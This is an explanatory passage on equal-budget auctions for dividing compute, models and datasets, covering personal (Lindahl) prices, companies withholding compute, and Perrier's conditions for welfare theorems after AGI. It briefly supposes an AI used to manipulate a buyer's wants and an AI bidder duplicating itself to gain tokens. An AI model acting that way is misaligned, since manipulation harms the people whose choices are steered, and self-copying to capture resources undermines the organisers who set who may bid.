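The auction rations goods when one person's use leaves less for others. Compute is such a good, but a thousand researchers can train on copies of the same records, and anyone who holds a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) can copy them for almost nothing. Plaut (2021), in *Algorithms for Fair Public and Private Resource Allocation*, treats dividing goods such as food or cars, where people receive their own bundles, as a separate problem from making decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to build a communal pool.

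Suppose a model that already exists is worth $80 to Ana and $40 to Ben. If each copy is priced at $60, Ben goes without, and $40 of value is lost even though making his copy would have cost nothing. Giving everyone a free copy would avoid this loss and pass the envy test, since everyone would have the same thing. Where a model is safe to release, the organisers should leave its weights out of the auction and ration only the chips that run it.

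Somebody still has to pay for the next model or dataset. Suppose a new dataset would cost $90 to make and is again worth $80 to Ana and $40 to Ben. Neither would buy it alone, but together they value it at $120. One solution, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, is to charge each person a different price for the same thing. Ana would pay $60 and Ben $30, in proportion to what the dataset is worth to each of them.

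With personal prices, a single project that either happens or doesn't can have many acceptable splits. Any split in which Ana pays between $50 and $80 would satisfy both her and Ben, so the organisers need a further rule, such as proportionality. Personal prices also give Ben a reason to lie. If he claims the dataset is worth only $10 to him, he will pay $10 and Ana $80, and he will have the same data as she does.

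### Holding compute back

An equal-budget auction sells everything in the pool, so no owner can hold back supply. If the benchmark instead uses ordinary market prices, a private company can raise those prices by withholding some of what it owns. Suppose one company owns 100 units of compute, and buyers would take all of them at $1 each or 75 of them at $1.50. Selling everything brings in $100, while selling 75 units brings in $112.50, so the company leaves a quarter of its compute idle.

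Buyers with equal budgets all face the same higher price, so they still don't envy one another. But the proof that the auction wastes nothing relies on everything useful being sold, and here some of it isn't.

A levy on idle as well as working chips could remove the company's motive to leave chips idle. If the company had to pay half the market value of all its compute, it would keep $50 after selling everything, but only $37.50 after selling 75 units. Inspectors would have to find the idle chips, though, and the company could still restrict supply later by building fewer chips.

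### AI that changes wants or becomes a bidder

All of this assumes that people's wants are their own and that everyone agrees who may bid. Suppose a company that rents out compute uses a persuasive AI to convince Ben that he needs compute as much as Ana does. As before, this raises the price of compute to 1.50 tokens and leaves Ben with 50 units of each resource. Judged by his old tastes, his bundle is worth 50 instead of 57. The auction still has one answer and nobody envies anybody, but it is hard to call the result fair to Ben.

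In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines how such changes affect the first welfare theorem, which generalizes the proof that the auction wastes nothing. A companion paper with the same title (Perrier, 2026) does the same for the second welfare theorem, under which a government can reach any efficient division by redistributing wealth and letting people trade. Each paper lists seven conditions, and the two lists overlap.

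| Subject | Conditions in the first paper | Conditions in the second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Settled before trade begins | Fixed, or set by a rule that is the same in every context |
| Rights | Each has a price, an owner or legal protection | Rights that money can't replace are enforced |
| AI agents | They serve their users' interests, or a charge corrects the difference | None |
| Changing wants | Nobody alters another's wants without payment or regulation | Nobody does so between redistribution and trade |
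| Conflicting preferences within one AI | None | A stable rule selects which preference counts |
| Copying and self-modification | None | Irrelevant, priced or regulated |
| Checking | Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability | Officials can detect any departure from the plan |
| Markets | Nobody can move prices, and everyone always wants a little more of something | Suitable prices exist for the chosen division |

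The first paper's conditions are sufficient for the market outcome to be efficient. If one fails, the proof no longer applies, but the outcome may still be efficient. The second paper's conditions are necessary only for the standard method of proof, which finds prices by drawing a flat boundary between what is possible and what people would prefer. Perrier acknowledges that other methods might succeed without them.

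Neither paper therefore shows that advanced AI will make markets wasteful. The first theorem also assumes much of what it needs, because its definition of a market equilibrium already requires that rights are covered and that AI agents' choices suit their users. With those assumptions, the classical proof needs almost no change. The papers are more useful as checklists for designing an auction. They deal with efficiency, not fairness, so a division that gave one person everything could meet every condition. They also don't prove that an equilibrium exists or that there is only one.

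The first paper shows that there is a limit to the damage a badly matched AI agent can do. If the agent is never wrong about a bundle's value by more than some amount, its user loses at most twice that amount. Suppose the best bundle Ana can afford is worth 57 to her, and her agent can be wrong by up to 3 points. At worst, the agent rates that bundle at 54 and gives the same rating to one worth 51, so the bundle it buys is worth at least 51 to her. The limit takes prices as given, so it doesn't cover a faulty agent used by millions of people, whose combined orders would change prices.

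Who gets a budget has a large effect on the auction. Suppose an AI system that wants only compute receives 100 tokens of its own. The price of compute doubles to 2 tokens, and the AI buys half of the compute. The value of Ana's bundle to her falls from 57 to 34, and the value of Ben's to him falls from 57 to 48. Perrier separates the ability to act independently from having interests that matter, so an AI could bid skilfully for its user without getting a budget of its own. A market can't determine which AI systems have such interests, so the organisers have to decide before the sale. They also have to decide how copies count, or an AI could gain tokens by duplicating itself.

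### Sorting the failures

The auction can fail as a benchmark in three ways: it may not give a single answer, its answer may drift, or someone may manipulate it.

| Problem | Kind of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several sets of prices | Indeterminate | Choose the highest product of utilities |
| Burdens | Indeterminate | Divide them together with benefits |
| Training runs and indivisible items | Indeterminate | Take turns, draw lots or use slightly unequal budgets |
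| Personal prices for shared data | Indeterminate for a single project, and open to manipulation | Share costs in proportion, and check what people claim |
| Compute held back | Manipulation | Charge for idle chips |
| People's wants change as they learn | Drift | Repeat the auction |
| A seller changes people's wants | Manipulation | Regulate persuasion |
| AI systems as bidders | Indeterminate until somebody decides who counts, then open to manipulation by copying | Fix the list of bidders before the sale |

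Circularity does no harm by itself, so it doesn't belong in the table. Charging for copies of an existing model fits none of the three kinds, because it can shut people out of something that would cost nothing to share even when the auction gives one steady answer that nobody has manipulated.
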